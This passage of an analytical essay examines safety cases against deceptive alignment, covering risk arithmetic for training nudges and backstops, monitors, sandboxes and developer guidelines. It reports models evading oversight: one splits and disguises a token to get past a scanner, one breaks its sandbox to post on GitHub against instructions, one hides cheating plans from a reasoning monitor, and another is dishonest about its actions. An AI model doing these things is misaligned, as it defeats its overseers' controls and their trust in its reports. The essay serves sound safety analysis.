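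More broadly, Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI focus too much on tests just before release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because the test planes didn't crash. Their outline of a case against deceptive alignment therefore includes evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. A training rationale fits naturally into such a safety case, since it explains why the developers expected their training choices to produce a safe model.

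They also want someone to take responsibility for accepting whatever risk remains. As an example of reducing risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that they say cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer shouldn't simply accept the remaining 1%, because that figure assumes that the tests detect scheming. Under the formula, the total risk also includes the cases in which the tests miss it.

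In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that developers list the simplifications in their argument and show that each is close enough to the truth for the decision being made. For an inductive-bias argument, one such simplification might be that training behaves like Bayes' rule. Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent and had to consider whether it might scheme. Looking for weak points led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They also devised tests of whether the decision-maker understands the argument, but have not yet tried them on anyone.

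### The objection that the numbers are made up

The 70% and 30% in the example are invented, and a developer who put such figures in a real safety case would mostly be guessing. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of expressing confidence as a number and only one had a positive view. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that some proposed methods for calculating confidence give implausible results and that the methods' supporters usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them.

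Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid these criticisms because they apply it only to arguments that have already passed a soundness check, and because its totals are deliberately cautious. This only partly answers the criticisms, because calculating totals cautiously can't correct an overconfident estimate of a single premise, and the soundness check is the hardest part for inductive-bias arguments.

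A better reply is that the decision requires some judgement about these quantities anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that risk managers often have to get contested probabilities from expert opinion, and that doing nothing is also a choice with risks. A developer who uses the argument's own 1% in effect assumes the argument is certainly sound, which is a less plausible guess than 70%. Littlewood and Strigini describe what can happen without numbers in aviation. A standard for aircraft software set no numerical limit on errors because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. It relied instead on good practice and documentation, which in their view fell far short of the assurance required.

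Ord and colleagues also apply the objection to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and people should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

Using ranges shows more clearly how much the guesses matter. If the chance that the argument is sound lies between 50% and 90%, and the risk if it is unsound lies between 10% and 50%, the total risk in the invented example lies between 1.9% and 25.5%. A system with a limit of 1% fails under every combination, so the exact figures don't matter. With a limit of 10%, the result depends on which guesses one prefers, and a developer who reported 9.7% as a pass would be claiming precision that the estimates don't have.

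## Combining nudges with constraints as backstops

If a developer's risk comes to 9.7% and the limit is 1%, the developer can keep working on the argument or plan for it being wrong. A hybrid rationale uses a nudge to make the wanted model likely and a backstop to limit the harm if training produces an unwanted model anyway.

Let $F$ be the event that the nudge fails, so that training produces an unwanted model, and let $B$ be the event that the backstop fails. The risk of harm is then

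$$P(F \text{ and } B) = P(F) \times P(B \mid F).$$

With $P(F)$ at 9.7%, a backstop that fails 5% of the time leaves a risk of about 0.5%. But if it fails in half the cases where the nudge has failed, the risk is about 4.9%. The risk stays within the 1% limit only if the backstop fails in at most about 10% of those cases.

Developers can easily get the second factor wrong, because they usually measure how often a backstop fails in general. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, while working on a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately and tried to get hold of them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner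 did not detect it. Such a scanner might catch nearly every token that a programmer pastes by accident, but that would be weak evidence that it can stop a model that is trying to get past it.

A sandbox's track record can mislead in the same way. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a model. OpenAI told the same model to post some results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step, so their behaviour would have made the sandbox look more secure than it was.

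A backstop's average failure rate depends on which unwanted models training produces. Suppose training has a 10% chance of producing an unwanted model. Of the unwanted models, 90% are clumsy and get past the backstop 1% of the time, while the other 10% are careful and get past it 90% of the time. The backstop then fails against 9.9% of unwanted models, and the total risk is just under 1%. If 30% are careful, the backstop fails against about 28%, and the total risk is about 2.8%. Developers can build clumsy models to test a backstop on, but it is much harder to build a convincing example of a model more careful than any they have seen.

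### What different backstops rule out

Developers can use transparency checks during training to rule out models with a recognisable internal sign of deception or another unwanted trait. If the sign appears, they can stop the run or go back to an earlier version of the model. OpenAI's monitoring in August 2026 worked partly along these lines, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produced and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examined its actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this added 20% to the cost of running the models it monitored. It expected its teams to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious breach was false.

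A developer who relies on a check for some sign of an unwanted model assumes that training would not find an unwanted model without that sign. Every such check depends on this assumption about inductive bias. If the tool can't detect unwanted models that lack the sign, repeating the check adds little, because every inspection will miss them.

A precursor check looks for something a model needs before it can behave badly. Carlsmith's conditions for scheming, for instance, include an understanding of the training process and a goal that extends beyond the episode. A model that lacks either can't be a schemer. This check is easier to trust than a search for deception itself, because a model that doesn't yet have a reason to deceive anyone has no reason to hide the precursor.

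The precursor has to be necessary, however, and developers have to find it before the model can use it. An understanding of training is a poor choice because it comes with general knowledge of the world, so most useful models will probably have it. A long-term goal would be better, but it is much less clear how to test for one.

Developers also need to know how quickly the precursor could appear. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic makes little apparent progress for a long time and then settles on an exact method. If a precursor appeared that suddenly, a model could pass one inspection and be deceptive by the next. He also cites copies of the language model BERT that had the same further training but sometimes generalised completely differently on later tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that a clean result in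 one training run applies to another.

Limits on capability work whatever the model's goals are. For example, a model that can't find security holes can't break into a bank. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for systems at the "High" capability level, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level. In August 2026 OpenAI accordingly required its strictest security for work on its Astra models, after determining that they might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. A developer can also choose not to build a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that the company would unilaterally hold back further scaling as needed.

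OpenAI's leaders later proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if they could no longer understand what it could do. The joint-failure formula leaves out this harm because it counts only harm from unwanted models. So a limit on capability can be useful even when the nudge has worked.

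Such a limit works only if developers can measure capability. OpenAI's leaders suggest starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit. A model could also deliberately underperform when tested, a possibility that OpenAI's 2025 framework lists for further research. If the nudge failed to prevent deception, the model would have a reason to underperform, and doing so would make the limit fail too.

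A developer can also design the training setup to remove an incentive for bad behaviour. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers proposed one such method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now and benefit from it later. In one of their experiments, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push a single box into a hole in view of a camera. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box so it could push in more boxes for extra reward. Under MONA, each step gets credit only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is for the longer task. Blocking the camera earned no credit, and the agent behaved as intended.

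MONA removes the reward for multi-step tricks that the overseer would not approve of. It does nothing against single-step tricks, and the incentive for multi-step ones returns if the overseer judges steps by their eventual outcomes. MONA can also make an agent less capable, because the agent can't learn a good plan whose steps the overseer doesn't appreciate.

A hybrid rationale also can't rely on MONA to exclude a model that already has a long-term goal, because that model could take the approved step every time and score as well as an honest one. Against such a model, MONA acts as a second nudge, and it may fail for the same reason as the first.

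Limits on access rule out any harm that requires something the model can't reach, such as the internet or a company's code. They work whatever the model's goals are, as long as the model can't find a way around them and people don't carry its output past them, for example by running code it wrote. These limits make a model less useful, so developers relax them when they release it.

### A second channel that may be perfect

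Safety engineers have worked on the same problem of joint failure. In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby analysed systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. One could be the complicated software that normally shuts down a nuclear reactor, and the other a much simpler backup. The complicated channel almost certainly has faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. The backup may be simple enough for thorough analysis to support the claim that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no faults.

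Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complicated channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the backup contains a fault. If both numbers are known, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B.$$

For example, if the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands on average.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary channels doesn't generally give the probability that both fail, because they tend to fail on the same hard demands, as separately written versions of a program do. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the backup has a fault instead of how often it fails. The answer is the same for every demand, so it doesn't depend on which demands the main channel fails on. Their result is an upper bound on the probability that both channels fail,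 because it assumes a faulty backup fails every time the main channel does.

This pessimism is useful when the threat is a deceptive model. Such a model may search for a hole in the backstop and misbehave only after finding one, which would make an ordinary failure rate meaningless. If $p_A$ is the chance that training produced an unwanted model and $p_B$ is the chance that the backstop has any hole, their product already assumes that the model finds the hole. Multiplying them still requires that whether the backstop has a hole be independent of which model training produced.

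It also requires known values for the two probabilities. In practice people are unsure of both, and one mistake can make both estimates worse. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem of dependence to the assessor's uncertainty.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that developers badly misunderstand how their models work. In that case the nudge has a 52% chance of failing, and the backstop has a 41% chance of having a hole. Otherwise the chances are 5% and 1%. On average the nudge still fails 9.7% of the time and the backstop has a hole 5% of the time, as in the first example. But the chance of both is

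$$0.1 \times 0.52 \times 0.41 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 2.2\%,$$

which is more than four times the 0.5% that comes from multiplying the averages. Nearly all of that risk comes from the case in which the developers misunderstand their models.

This is a good reason to choose a backstop that doesn't depend on the same theory as the nudge. If the nudge rests on a claim about how networks represent goals, a transparency tool built on that claim is a poor backstop. Physical disconnection from the internet would be better, because it works the same way however networks represent goals.

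Few AI backstops could plausibly be perfect. A trained monitor will make some mistakes, so a developer can claim only a failure rate for it. A stop mechanism is a better candidate. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI has a "Control Room" that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. OpenAI built this control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so each research job doesn't need its own way to shut down. Engineers could perhaps analyse such a mechanism well enough to have high confidence in it. But a person or monitor still has to notice the problem and give the instruction, and that part is far from perfect.

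Even a perfect stop mechanism provides less protection than a reactor's backup. Shutting down a reactor puts it in a safe state, but stopping a model may not undo what it has already done, such as copying passwords to an outside server.

Independent backstops may become harder to build as developers hand more security work to AI. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the same training method produced both the guarding model and the model it contains, one mistaken inductive-bias argument could cause both to fail. The two models might still differ, but a developer would need evidence that they fail independently before multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail.

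### Training a model to pass the check

If a check reveals that a model is deceptive, training the model until it passes the check may not remove the deception. The model can pass either by no longer being deceptive or by staying deceptive in a form the check doesn't detect, and training rewards both equally.

Suppose 1,000 training runs produce 900 wanted models and 100 unwanted ones, and a check catches 95 of the unwanted models while passing every wanted one. If the developers discard the models that fail, 5 of the remaining 905 are unwanted, or about 0.6%. If they instead train the 95 until they pass, perhaps 60 become wanted models and 35 learn to evade the check. That leaves 40 unwanted models out of 1,000, or 4%, and the developers can't use the check to find them because all 40 pass it.

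In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported using a monitor to read the reasoning that a model wrote out while solving programming tasks. The monitor was good at catching cheating at first, but the researchers then trained the model with a penalty whenever the monitor found it planning to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans in its reasoning, so the monitor was no longer good at catching it.

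In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines meant to prevent this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good. This removes the direct pressure, but some indirect pressure may remain, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, and changes that improve one can affect the other.

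Choosing between models can weaken a check too, even if nobody trains on its results. Suppose developers keep retraining from scratch until a model passes. If only 10% of runs produce unwanted models, and the check misses 5% of those, a model that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being unwanted, and the developers usually need just one attempt. But if the nudge was wrong and 99% of runs produce unwanted models, a model that passes has an 83% chance of being unwanted. The developers would need about 17 attempts on average, so they could notice the problem by counting attempts.

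This matters for how developers respond to bad test results. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, so the tests worked as a backstop. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a news report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, which is a reasonable way to fix known faults. But if the next version passes those tests, that will be weaker evidence of alignment than a pass at the first attempt would have been, particularly if OpenAI used the failures to guide the new training.

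Training on known failures sometimes helps. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents with its long-running model and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. Comparing test results with behavior in use partly guards against merely teaching a model to pass the tests, but it would not expose a deceptive model that behaved well in both settings.

The simplest remedy is to keep some checks out of training and not use their results to decide how to train the next version. The drawback is that developers must either leave the problems these checks find only partly fixed or build new checks afterwards. Keeping checks separate also gets harder if each generation of models learns from text that describes the checks used on the previous one.

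### What OpenAI's guidelines rest on

In its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI asks for all the parts of a hybrid rationale. It says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model.

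Some of OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines rest on what it expects training to produce. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes measures to find and repair flawed training environments, including ones where a model could score well by cheating. If cheating no longer earns reward, the model should be less likely to develop a tendency to cheat. This is a sensible nudge, but it works best against cheating that reviewers can recognise.

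Other guidelines rest on tests. OpenAI wants developers to measure alignment throughout training, stress-test models in the worst cases and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. Recognising tests too often should block further progress. This threshold is a precursor check, because recognising tests is a precursor to behaving well only in tests. It assumes that developers can tell when a model has recognised a test, which is easiest when the model's reasoning mentions being tested.

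The backstops are containment and monitoring, along with the power to stop a run. Developers should test the sandbox by having partly trained models attack it, and keep tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. If nobody responds in time to a priority alert, the run should pause automatically. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, should trigger plans to pause every affected run.

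OpenAI also wants a check on the argument itself. Another member of the team writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This directly addresses the worry that designers choose a convenient story, though everyone involved still works for the company that wants the model.

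The blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count a misaligned attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. The joint-failure formula supports counting these attempts, because the nudge has failed even when a backstop stops the attempt. Developers who record only the harm that gets through lose their best evidence about how often the nudge fails.

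### How the weight moves as a model is released

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a fuller account of which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. OpenAI writes that during research "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. In this report's terms, OpenAI relies mostly on backstops at this stage and doesn't claim that its nudges and tests are enough.

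Those backstops have failed too. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models, and it rebuilt its research systems with several barriers between a model and the internet. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training still got limited internet access through a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that looks up network addresses, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A single barrier with many small openings is unlikely to be perfect, so OpenAI's use of several layers is reasonable. But the layers share a network, so their failures may not be independent.

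When employees start using a model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and controls built into the system. This is partly unavoidable, because a model without any such access can't do much useful work.

It also means that OpenAI needs more confidence in the model just as some of the backstops weaken. Suppose that when the model is unwanted, containment and monitoring together fail 5% of the time during research and 50% of the time after release. For the total risk to stay the same, the chance that the model is unwanted has to fall tenfold, from 9.7% to just under 1%. The evidence collected between the two stages has to account for that reduction.

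Most of that evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, calls these tests "proxies" and treats their reliability in unfamiliar situations as a central research question. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour to suit what it thinks the tester wants. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect recognising a test to make models look better than they are. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in use, so the tests helped to compare them.

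This is useful evidence about ordinary misbehaviour, such as ignoring a warning. But OpenAI still depends on the expected results of training, and on whatever backstops remain after release, to protect against a model that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

### Anthropic's reports and outside assessors

Anthropic has also tried to write out the whole argument for a released model, Claude Opus 4, which was then its model of most concern. Its pilot report on sabotage risk, published in October 2025, concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that its models would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have consistent dangerous goals, based largely on tests and on experience with its use. It also argued that the model would struggle to carry out a complicated plan unnoticed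 because its capabilities were limited, particularly its ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. Anthropic monitored the model's use within the company as a further backstop.

A limit of this sort is a good backstop for one model because it doesn't assume that the model is honest. But it has to be established again for each new model, since a more capable model may not have it. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also shows how a transparency check can support a behavioural test. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour in those tests therefore depended partly on recognising them, which its answers alone would not have revealed.

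Outside assessors may make such arguments easier to trust. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026. One, Goodfire, will study models' internals, partly to monitor training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions.

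| Claim that Apollo will assess | What it rests on | How it could be true of a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Expected results of training | The model acquired a subversive goal without any reward for subversion |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | Tests | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Observation of use | The model has not yet had a good enough opportunity |
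| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Backstop | Nobody acts on the detection in time |

If the claim about detection is false, the claims about tests and internal use are much weaker, because developers might have missed subversion. The claim about training incentives depends less on detection, since Apollo can inspect the training data and rewards directly, but it also provides the least evidence about a model that is already deceptive. The case therefore depends heavily on whether subversive reasoning would be detectable, and OpenAI itself has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

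Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions, along with the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. Limited access matters most for the claim about detection, because an assessor who sees only selected records can't easily tell how much the monitors missed.
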